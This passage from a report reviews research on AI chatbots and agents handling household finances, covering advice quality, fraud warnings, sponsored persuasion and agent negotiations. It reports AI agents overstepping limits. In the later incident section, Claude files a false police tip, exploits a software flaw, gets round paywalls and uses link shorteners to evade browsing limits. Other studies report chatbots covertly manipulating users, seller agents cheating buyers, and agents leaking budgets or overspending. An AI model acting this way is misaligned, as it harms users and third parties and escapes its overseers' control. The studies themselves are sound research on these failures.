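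Programmers can supervise an agent more easily than typical households can. They are often at the screen while it works, so they can easily step in. They can usually recognize bad work, and if they can't, the program may crash or fail a test within minutes. They can also restore an earlier version of a file. A saver whose agent has picked an expensive fund sees no error message and may be unable to undo the transfer. She is less likely to recognize a fault and has more trouble looking for one, so under the checking inequality we should expect her to check less than a programmer would.

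Households may therefore turn off approval requests, as the programmers do, without also interrupting the agent when needed. Turning off approvals takes no knowledge and saves time immediately, but to know when to interrupt, a saver has to be watching the agent and have some understanding of what it is doing. For example, an agent that rebalances a portfolio at 6 a.m. will usually have finished before its user wakes up.

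The difference matters most for people who know little about the task. When coding sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of theirs without producing anything, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. They gave up because they could see that something was wrong. A novice whose agent is investing her pension badly can't see that, so she may keep using it.

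## Experiments on how people judge AI financial advice

A novice who can't recognize a bad investment has to rely on the AI to choose good ones. Researchers have tested how good AI financial advice is, and whether people notice when it is bad or when the chatbot giving it is working for a seller.

### A lifetime of following ChatGPT

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues estimated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice every year of their adult lives. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and save, and one asking how to invest. They kept 952 people's messages after removing those that looked AI-written or were too vague. The average description of someone's finances was 43 words long, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

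The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who started work at 22 with no savings, retired at 65 and died by 90. For each person in each year, the program picked a message written by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and changed the numbers to fit the simulated person. GPT-5.2, the latest ChatGPT model at the time of the analysis, answered in up to 200 words. A second model converted the answer into dollar amounts for spending, bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks and other risky assets such as cryptocurrency. The program then drew the year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random, and the next year started from the new balances.

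One simulated 26-year-old, for example, had $24,380 saved and took home $62,223 a year. The message to GPT-5.2 came from someone who wanted to go out more but struggled to justify spending money. GPT-5.2 advised keeping an emergency fund, automatically investing 15% to 25% of pay and spending the rest without guilt. The second model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for diversified stock funds and $5,400 for bonds.

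Following the advice would move most people closer to what they should do under standard economic theory, which is to build up emergency savings, own diversified stocks and take less risk later in life. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than $10,000. In the simulation, almost everyone came to own stocks, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. A single round of advice would raise the share of respondents who owned stocks by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model.

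The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. After losing a job, simulated people cut their spending by about half, as much as their income had fallen, even though they had emergency savings. In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a common rule of thumb, so people spent less than they could afford. GPT-5.2's advice also tended to cover where to put new savings but not how to rebalance existing investments, which Wealthfront's software did automatically. A detailed prompt written by the researchers, of a kind few households would write, improved the advice after a job loss but not the rebalancing.

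These results show what would happen to people who obeyed the advice, and many won't. The simulation also contains only one diversified stock fund, so it can't show whether the advice would lead people to a cheap fund or an expensive one. It leaves out insurance, housing and credit altogether. (Choukhmane and colleagues cite early work by Moss and co-authors on investors with an AI-powered adviser. The investors did act on its recommendations, but those who intervened more tended to get worse returns for the risk they took.)

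### Different messages, different advice

Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation using messages from one group of people at a time to see who would get better advice. Pay, job losses and market returns stayed the same, so any gap between groups came from the messages and the answers to them.

| Who wrote the messages | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions | 4.1% lower than for people who missed none | 1.6 points less in stocks |
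| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice | 5.7% lower than for people who had | Lower savings |
| Women | 4.1% lower than for men | 2.9 points less in stocks |

The first gap is small compared with the advice's potential effect. At some ages, following the advice would raise the average share of savings held in stocks by as much as 40 percentage points. So people who know little about finance could gain a lot from it, even if experts gained slightly more. However, the lower-scoring group includes people who got four out of five questions right, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who would get none right.

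Men's messages more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, while women's more often mentioned debt and safe savings products. The model might also have treated men and women differently. To separate these explanations, the researchers took the 83% of messages that didn't reveal the writer's sex and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman." When women's messages carried the female label, the model recommended a share in diversified stock funds that was 1.5 percentage points lower, in a given year, than when men's messages carried the male label. About two-thirds of that difference came from what people wrote and one-third from the label. Labels for race made no clear difference.

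A woman using the chatbot would be unlikely to notice that her sex had affected the answer, because she sees only the answer to her own message. Asking again as a man wouldn't reliably reveal the effect either. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same message five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points, which would hide an effect of half a point. They could detect the effect because they averaged thousands of answers.

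### Talking people out of mistakes

People may reject good advice because of their beliefs about money. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change such beliefs. Participants rated their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts the market, on a scale from −100 to 100, without being told that the statements were wrong. They then discussed the misconception they agreed with most with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which the researchers had supplied with finance professors' reasoning.

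Participants' agreement with the misconception fell about 30 points more than their agreement with a neutral statement they discussed in the same way. The drop was still present ten days later among those who returned. Most participants ended up close to neutral rather than disagreeing with the misconception.

People who rated their own financial sophistication as below average shifted by about 23 points more than those who rated it above average. They also found the chatbot more credible, which explained part of the difference. This is encouraging evidence that AI could help the people who know least, but they may also be more likely to believe a chatbot when it is wrong.

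In a second experiment, some participants discussed their misconception with a chatbot that had not been instructed to correct it. On average, they changed their minds no more than people who had done an unrelated task. However, 27.6% of them agreed with the misconception more strongly afterward, by at least five points, compared with 10.8% of people who did the unrelated task and about 20% of those who wrote down their reasons without a chatbot.

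When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o whether it agreed with a misconception, it sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed, so some participants may have talked to a chatbot that supported their mistake. The uninstructed chatbot is also closer to what most people use. Someone who thinks last year's best fund will be the best again is likely to ask which fund that was, without asking whether her belief is true.

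The chatbot instructed to correct people lowered agreement by 49 points more than the unrelated task did, but this figure probably overstates its effect. Only that chatbot held a conversation of several turns. The researchers also excluded participants in that group who sent too few relevant messages. They kept 76% of the group, compared with at least 95% of each of the other groups, and the more attentive participants who remained may have been easier to persuade.

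A third experiment varied how advanced the chatbot's arguments were. Arguments at the participant's own level reduced agreement by 54 points. Arguments well below that level reduced it by about 29 points less, and participants found the chatbot less convincing and less competent. Arguments well above the participant's level worked about as well as matched ones.

The experiment couldn't test whether simple explanations put beginners off. Participants rated their own sophistication from 1 to 7, and a mismatched chatbot had to be at least three levels away, so someone who chose 2 couldn't get an argument that was too simple for her. Those who did get one considered themselves fairly knowledgeable. Such people had been harder to persuade in the first experiment, which may account for some of the 29 points. The result is better read as a warning against talking down to people who think they know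 a lot. Some of them will be wrong about how much they know, since confidence and test scores were only loosely related among the Italian bank customers.

All three experiments measured what people said they believed. They don't show that anyone sold a bad fund or started saving.

People may also tell a chatbot things they would hide from a person. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by So, Sussman and Yang in which participants rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones. But participants were less willing to share information with an adviser about trouble caused by frivolous spending than by a medical emergency, and embarrassment made them more inclined toward the AI. Someone ashamed of her debts might therefore get better help from a chatbot because she tells it everything, though she would also be telling a company that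 might want to sell her a loan.

### Warnings about fraud

Some people ask for advice after they have already fallen for a fraud, and a chatbot might go along with their enthusiasm because developers train chatbots partly on what users like. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested seven models on twelve investments. Three were sound, three were risky but legitimate, and six were fraudulent or close to it. One fund claimed to have earned 40% a year with no losing months. Another resembled Madoff's, with steady gains of 12% a year even during the 2008 crisis.

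The simulated user either asked for an honest assessment or said they were already keen. If the model gave a warning, the user pushed back, for instance by mentioning a friend who had done well from something similar. Powdthavee also had 1,201 American adults play the adviser and respond to the same messages.

People recommended the fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, and the models never did. Enthusiasm from the user didn't weaken the models' first warnings. When the user pushed back, 16% to 26% of people who had given a warning dropped it, depending on the type of fraud and how the conversation had begun, compared with 0% to 8% for the models. GPT-4o mini's warnings became much weaker after the user pushed back once, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger.

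Financial literacy made no measurable difference to how well participants stuck to their warnings. However, over three-quarters scored four or five out of five on a literacy test, so there were few low scorers to compare. Even among the high scorers, 13% to 23% dropped a warning under pressure. Like the relatives who help some older people with money, the participants were not professionals. A chatbot may well be better than such relatives at spotting fraud.

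The finding that the models never recommended a fraud depends partly on how strictly one defines a recommendation. GPT-4o classified all the models' answers, and Powdthavee had Claude classify 250 of them again. Their labels always matched on whether an answer contained a warning, but Claude counted 20% as recommending the investment and GPT-4o only 3.2%. The finding that the models warn people is therefore more reliable than the finding about recommendations.

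Every conversation also began with the user asking whether the investment was legitimate and what the red flags were. Many fraud victims don't ask, because they suspect nothing. A company can also make its chatbot's warnings milder. When Powdthavee instructed four of the models to be encouraging and match the user's enthusiasm, their warnings weakened by almost half a point on a five-point scale, though they never disappeared.

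The models also recommended sound investments, such as a cheap index fund, less often than people did (44% of the time, compared with 78%). A nervous saver could take the lack of a recommendation as a reason to stay in cash.

### Sounding like an expert

A user who can't judge the content of financial advice may go by how it sounds. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested the effect of style on 285 American adults. They wrote advice on eight decisions, such as whether to buy travel insurance or how to pay off credit card debt. Each piece had three versions, which gave the same recommendation for the same basic reasons but in the style of an AI system, a certified financial planner or an online forum. Participants saw the advice with the correct source, no source or a false one.

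Participants thought the planner's style was clearer and less likely to cause harm than the AI style, and that it came from a more knowledgeable source. When they compared all three versions side by side, 47% ranked the planner's style first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. The planner's style did equally well without a label. Only 7% said the displayed source had influenced their ranking.

The researchers generated the AI version with ChatGPT and rewrote it by hand in the other two styles, and no planner wrote any of the advice. Participants were therefore responding to a professional manner that had no additional expertise behind it and that a chatbot can adopt on request.

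Higher financial literacy didn't make participants more skeptical. Those who scored higher on the standard three literacy questions rated the source as slightly more knowledgeable. Their trust also depended a little more on how knowledgeable the source seemed, and they were a little more willing to follow advice they trusted. These effects were small, and the average score was 2.66 out of 3, so the sample included few people with very low scores. The advice was the same in every version, so the experiment shows how style affects trust but not whether participants could recognize a bad recommendation.

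Participants worried more when the stakes were high and when they had no established financial principle to judge the advice against. That caution would be useful with pensions and insurance. But they rated advice more favorably in familiar situations, which could make them less careful about the decisions they make most often.

Webb (2026) registered a plan, *AI & Delegation and Source Labelling*, for a trial that is closer to delegation, with 600 Australian adults. Participants choose a credit card, see a recommendation from a "Bank Advisor", an "AI Advisor" or an unnamed source, and then accept or override it. Some first learn that an earlier choice saved or cost them $31. The trial also measures financial literacy, so it could show whether people who know less about finance are more likely to accept the recommendation.

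### Trusting an agent one helped to design

Letting a user help design her agent can make it serve her better. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in Britain, using household energy decisions. Each person filled in a survey about their values, home and family, and a language model used it to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description and answered three questions, comparing their answers with those of an agent that used the description. If the agent's answer was very different from theirs, Fell revised the description and tried again.

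In a survey after the interviews, ten of the twelve people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But the survey also asked them new questions, which their agents answered separately, and some agents agreed with their person on nearly everything while others agreed on almost nothing. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and the agents never chose a neutral answer, although people sometimes did. One question was about a plan to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favor and the person against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry. Nobody had discussed car charging in the interviews, so the agents relied on general principles.

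Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine". The participants had mostly seen answers that were right from the start or that Fell had fixed, and they had no indication of where the agent was still untested. Human advisers in the Australian experiment similarly won trust on easy topics. Participants may also have trusted the agent because they were proud of having helped to make it, or because they took general statements to be about them personally, as people do with horoscopes. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds.

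Twelve people are too few to show how common any of this is. The participants had no settled views on some of these questions, so they might also have disagreed with their own earlier answers. But many savers have no settled view on how much risk to take with their pension, and they too could mistake an agent's fluent answer for their own opinion. One participant, who couldn't make sense of energy tariffs, was happy to let an AI find the best one. All twelve initially wanted an agent that would act only with their permission, though some could imagine giving it more freedom once they had come to trust it.

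### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave some chatbots a hidden aim, whereas the chatbots described so far in this section had no reason to mislead anyone. In their randomized trial, 233 people considered either imaginary purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options included products that were excessive or would make the buyer dependent on them. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot and rated them again.

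The study compared a neutral assistant, meant to help participants, with two manipulative chatbots. One had secret instructions to push a harmful option, and the other had the same instructions plus a set of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative chatbot. For the neutral assistant, the paper gives both 28% and 36%. Participants switched to the good option in about 32% of cases with the neutral assistant and about 5% with the manipulative chatbots.

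Most people who discussed a purchase with a manipulative chatbot still called it helpful (87% when it had no special tactics and 79% when it did). Without being asked about hidden motives, 13% of the first group and 29% of the second mentioned signs of them. The tactics thus made the manipulation easier to notice without making it clearly more harmful. A company that wanted to steer its customers would only need to tell the chatbot what to sell, without giving it special tactics.

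Participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful purchase. People who trusted AI more also seemed somewhat more vulnerable, though this could be due to chance. The choices were hypothetical, and participants might have been more careful with their own money. But the index fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues also found that a chatbot could steer people toward the worse choice.

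### Paid recommendations

Sellers already pay to appear in chatbots. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising in its AI search summaries to desktop computers in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ChatGPT ads were reportedly earning revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million. The paper also describes an experiment by Wu and co-authors on 23 leading models. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when the operator's instructions gently favored it.

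Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether shoppers notice attempts to steer them toward sponsored products. In two experiments, 2,012 people who often read e-books each chose one from a large catalog to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

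Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books they thought were promoted. Their accuracy score is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no promotion scored zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
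| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting these books first barely changed that share, while persuasion roughly tripled it. The warning and labels helped people identify the sponsored books, but the small drop in how many chose one could be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion reduced sponsored choices by about a third but made detection much rarer, so a company afraid of getting caught might accept the reduction.

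Participants were also more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page. They could swap their book for $1, and those a chatbot had tried to persuade were about as likely to keep it as anyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book was only about 5 percentage points lower. Customers who like the product and the service have little reason to complain, so a company that judges its chatbot by customer satisfaction would find nothing wrong.

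The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average no worse than the others, and people may have lost nothing by choosing them. A sponsored financial product costs the buyer more if the seller raises charges to pay for the promotion. Readers can also tell within a few chapters whether they like a book, but savers may never learn that their fund was overpriced.

Users can partly defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that adding a short request for a table was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table puts the cheaper option next to the sponsored one, so even someone who knows little about the product can compare prices. This works only while the user still makes the choice, and an agent that buys for her may never show her the alternatives. She also has to suspect something before she thinks to ask. When Salvi and colleagues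 used a chatbot that did not try to hide its persuasion, only 22% of participants said they had noticed any bias.

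## Trials and incidents with AI agents that act for people

An agent with no sponsor or hidden aim can still cost its user money by striking a worse bargain than another agent would have. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let copies of Claude trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. The trial measured how much users lost this way and checked whether they noticed.

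### An office market run by agents

Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack. Employees couldn't approve deals or step in.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the most capable models available. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one version, which used Opus for every agent, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and employees then handed over the actual goods. Employees didn't know which version was real or how the versions differed until they had answered a survey about all four.

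People did better with Opus. It completed about two more deals for the same person than Haiku did. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Someone who traded as much as the average participant in the real market, just under three items each way, would have lost about $14 by having Haiku. (Opus may have found keener trading partners as well as bargaining harder, but the user gains either way.)

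The employees' ratings hardly reflected this. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal favored neither side, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could be due to chance. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

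A survey this small can miss a real difference. With 28 people, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the split reached at least 20 to 8. Fairness ratings that average 4 could also include complaints in both directions that cancel out. Some employees may therefore have noticed something, but the weaker model showed much more clearly in the prices than in the employees' opinions.

A participant would have struggled to notice the price difference between the models from her own deals. Anthropic compared 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, and found an average price gap of $3.64. The reported statistics imply that the gap had a standard deviation of about $9 across items. By the usual rule of two standard errors, she would have to sell about 25 items through both models before a $3.64 gap could be distinguished from chance. Most people will have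 only one agent, so they will have no other agent's prices to compare.

The participants were volunteers at an AI company and probably knew more about these models than most people do. But they had little reason to study deals worth $12, and might have examined a mortgage more carefully. The trial also shows users failing to notice that their agent was weaker, not an agent working against them, since Haiku's bargaining was aimed at a good deal for its users but was less effective.

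Employees who asked their agents to bargain aggressively were no more likely to sell their items and paid no less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interview. The choice of model mattered much more than the bargaining style in this trial, though choosing a style may make users feel they have some control over the price.

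Some faults were easier to see, such as when one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, falsely claimed that it had been busy moving into a new home. Neither fault did much harm. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

### Overspending and overpaying

Larger purchases leave more room for mistakes. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated negotiations over cars, electronics and homes in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. They bargained over 50 products with five budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and had instructions to get the lowest price it could and refuse anything over budget. The seller's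 agent knew the retail price and an estimate of what the product had cost the seller.

Some buyers' agents still exceeded their budgets, at rates ranging from 0.4% of negotiations for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator overall, overspent 2.7% of the time. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. The tightest budget was 20% below the seller's own cost, so the agent should not have bought at all. Overspending like this would do the most harm to people with little money to spare.

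When the budget was 20% above the retail price, some buyers' agents paid more than retail. The seller's agent would ask about the budget early on, the buyer's agent would reveal it despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller's agent would raise the price toward it. The DeepSeek models and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 never overpaid in this way.

Taken together, the models got smaller discounts when they had more to spend. The gap between the budgets with the largest and smallest discounts was nearly 9 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents with generous budgets settle too early. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Still, a user who gives her agent a high limit to save herself trouble may pay more, even if the agent breaks no rule she would think to check.

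Zhu and colleagues measured what a weaker agent costs its user in the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing they compared. Buyers with weak agents facing DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bargained with itself. Sellers with weak agents lost much more, accepting 7% to 14% less. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate these figures. But the average discount, which depends less on them, also fell from 6.1% with the strong buyer's agent to about 3% with the two weakest.

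A household that lets a weak agent buy a $30,000 car might therefore overpay by a few hundred dollars, and it could lose considerably more by letting the same agent sell one. All nine models are now old, and current ones may rarely go over budget. The difference between strong and weak models could last longer, because a household with a small model on its phone may face a merchant who can afford the best one.

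### What a seller can learn from the buyer's agent

A buyer's agent can also reveal how much its user would pay, even if it never mentions a budget. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 shop for wireless headphones in 720 simulated conversations. In half of them, the agent received a description of the consumer and no dollar figure. The consumers included a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters" and an audiophile who had spent thousands on a home listening setup. In the other half, the agent received only a budget and strict instructions to keep it secret.

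A second copy of Haiku played the seller, with five products priced from about $50 to $400. A third copy read the finished conversation and estimated the most the consumer would pay. The researchers had assigned each consumer a limit between $50 and $500, so they could compare the estimate with it.

| What the buyer's agent received | Rise in the estimate for each extra $1 of the consumer's limit | Average error |
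|---|---|---|
| A description of the consumer | $1.00 | $48 |
| A description with no words about money | $0.85 | $58 |
| The original description, with personal details later deleted from the conversation | $0.93 | $50 |
| A secret dollar budget | $0.21 | $92 |

The first row means that, on average, the estimates rose by the same amount as what the consumers would pay. Individual estimates were less accurate, and only 58% were within 25% of the true figure. The result hardly changed in 450 further conversations with different descriptions and instructions.

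The third row shows that the way an agent shops could be enough to reveal the limit. The student's agent questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked technical questions and didn't object to the most expensive pair. Both represented their users well. Telling an agent to be discreet can't easily prevent it from revealing the limit, because its questions reflect the preferences it must follow to be useful.

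Nobody overpaid, because the seller's prices were fixed apart from a discount of up to 10%. The researchers also set the limits, so the third copy of Haiku may have guessed them partly because it associates the same habits with the same kinds of people as they do. A real graduate student might have a rich family or a passion for headphones. One copy of a model may also be unusually good at interpreting another copy's output. Alavi and Nozari argue that any model trained on dialogue should behave similarly, but they tested only Haiku.

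If a real seller could make such estimates, it could offer the student a discount and charge the consultant full price for the same headphones. The consultant would see an ordinary price, and the agent would have followed every instruction. Buyers could reveal less by giving the agent a secret figure instead of a life story, but the agent would then have less information about what to look for. It would also have to keep the figure secret, which many of the older models in the car and home negotiations failed to do.

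### Buying a service nobody can judge

Financial advice and car repairs are harder to judge than headphones, which have a list price and reviews. They are credence goods, meaning that buyers often can't judge their quality even after the purchase, and an agent that buys them faces the same difficulty as its user. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for credence goods in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers.

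Each buyer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A buyer gains 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, and pays in either case. She gets 1.6 if she stays out of the market.

Without any rules, a seller earns most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. It will then work half the time, so at a price of p the buyer can expect

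0.5 × 10 − p.

This is at least 1.6 only if p is at most 3.4, so a buyer who understands the seller's incentives should refuse to pay more than that.

The researchers first ran 600 single-round markets, varying the rules and the sellers' instructions. With no rules and no particular objective, the sellers planned to cheat every time. They charged about 8 for the expensive treatment, and all the buyers stayed away. When the rules forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer took part.

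They then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds each for every combination of rules and instructions. Prices fell and most buyers entered, but sellers without instructions to care about the buyers kept cheating. In one set of markets, sellers had instructions to maximize their own profit, and buyers could recognize a seller who had let them down before. Buyers paid about 4.1 on average. Since they nearly always got the cheap treatment, they could expect only about 0.9 from each purchase, less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying out. The four buyers together earned $55 on average, but would have earned $102 if they had never bought.

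The buyers' agents seemed to judge sellers mainly by price, without working out what each seller gained by cheating. They resemble the naive customer in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, who never wonders what her adviser earns. A household whose agent hires the cheapest financial adviser could have the same problem and take the low fee as proof that the agent had done its job.

Past experience only sometimes protected buyers. When sellers had no particular objective, buyers who could recognize them earned $184 in total, while those who couldn't earned $103. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received didn't reliably help, although it did in an earlier experiment with human players. The human sellers in that experiment also cheated less consistently. Those whom buyers couldn't recognize gave the cheap treatment for 73% of big problems, while GPT-5.1 with no particular objective almost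 always planned to.

Instructions to the sellers made the biggest difference. When Erlei and Meub told the sellers to care about fairness or everyone's total earnings, the sellers rarely left a big problem untreated. But a household can't write the instructions for a seller's agent.

The cheating is weak evidence about how commercial agents behave, because the researchers called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and told GPT-5.1 to act as a participant and find a strategy. A model that cheats in an abstract game might treat someone it sees as a customer differently. The buyers' behavior also came from a game, but buyers have less reason to play badly. GPT-5.1 had correctly answered questions about the rules but kept buying at prices that lost money.

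### A false tip to the police

In all these trials, researchers were looking for faults. On July 18, 2026, an agent made a mistake on a real website when nobody was watching for one. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Claude filled in the form as a witness, claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene, and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a suspect.

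Claude had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms in general. Whoever wrote them had evidently thought about what could go wrong and still left this gap. A saver who asks an agent to find somewhere "cheap and sensible" for her pensions leaves many more gaps in her instructions.

Anthropic found the false tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it to the police, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police nine days later, and the police called the delay unacceptable. They already had the tip in their records but hadn't known about it because the notification email went to spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that nobody had forwarded the tip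 to investigators.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) adds that Claude had filed visa forms during tests. Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that in most cases Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task.

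Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. There are only a handful, all from tests and the company's internal use, so they can't show how often customers' agents do such things. The company has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring will catch this kind of behavior.

Even a company with its own monitoring team can take a long time to find a fault. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a session. It found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, which came to light in August through transcripts the search had left out. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as serious as the first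 four, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

A household has no such team, but it also has far less to search. If an agent submits three forms a month for a family, someone could read them all in a few minutes. The family also knows facts about itself that the agent's developer and the form's recipient don't. Suppose a woman's agent applies for life insurance and answers "no" to a question about heart medication because she never mentioned taking any. The insurer can't easily tell that the answer is false, and the developer doesn't know her medical history. If she read the form, she would see the mistake immediately, even if she knew nothing about insurance.

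But she may have no reason to read the log, because the application succeeds and the false answer lowers her premium. The error may surface only when her family makes a claim, and the insurer may then refuse to pay. The Philadelphia tip similarly caused no visible trouble that would have prompted anyone to investigate. A household that opens the log only after a sign of trouble could easily wait longer than 72 days.

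### Who could have seen each fault

These trials and incidents involve faults that different people were in a position to notice.

| Fault | Who was best placed to see it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a snowboard the user already owned | The user | The purchase itself |
| Going over the budget | The user | The payment |
| Paying more than the retail price | The user | The retail price, if she looks it up |
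| Charging for an expensive treatment and giving a cheap one | The other party | The seller's record of the work |
| Inventing a tip to the police | The provider | The agent's log |
| Getting around a restriction on a website | The provider | The agent's log |
| Bargaining less well than another model | Someone comparing many users | Prices for the same item with different agents |
| Settling early because the budget is large | Someone comparing many users | Discounts for users with different budgets |
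| Revealing what the user would pay | Someone comparing many users | Prices that different users pay for the same product |

A user who checks can spot faults that conflict with what she already knows, such as what she owns or how much she agreed to spend.

A household can't count on the other party to a deal to report its agent's mistakes, because that party often knows about the fault but gains from it. A seller that gives the cheap treatment knows it has done so, and one that works out how much a buyer would pay can charge more. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, had good reason to object to a false tip, but they had no sign that software had written it and never looked at it.

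The company that runs an agent has the logs and can search them for forbidden actions. It will have more trouble finding actions that are wrong only for a particular user, such as buying a snowboard for someone who already owns one. The company could also compare its users' results to find out which of its models bargain badly. Whether it would tell users depends partly on whether it also sells a better model at a higher price, which would give it an obvious reason to publicize the difference. A company whose only model is weak has no such reason.

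The last three faults in the table are the hardest for a household to discover, because no single transaction looks wrong. Customers also have nothing specific to complain about, so these faults would seldom appear in records like those kept of human advisers' misconduct.

Researchers could find these faults because they controlled both sides of each deal and could repeat it with a different agent. In an ordinary market, the provider of the buyer's agent and the seller each have their own records, and neither set shows what a different agent would have paid. An outsider could learn some of this by sending the same shopping request through several agents and comparing the prices, much as researchers sent trained customers to human advisers. Such tests are easy for headphones but harder for a mortgage or an insurance policy, because the price depends on the applicant and an invented applicant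 can't complete the purchase.

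## Rules and defaults that protect clients who do not check

Someone else can look for faults on clients' behalf. In 2001, stricter rules in five of Canada's ten provinces required every firm that sold only mutual funds to join a new supervisory body, the Mutual Fund Dealers Association. The other five provinces had no comparable rules until 2004, so researchers could compare households that faced the same financial markets under different rules.

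### Tighter supervision in Canada

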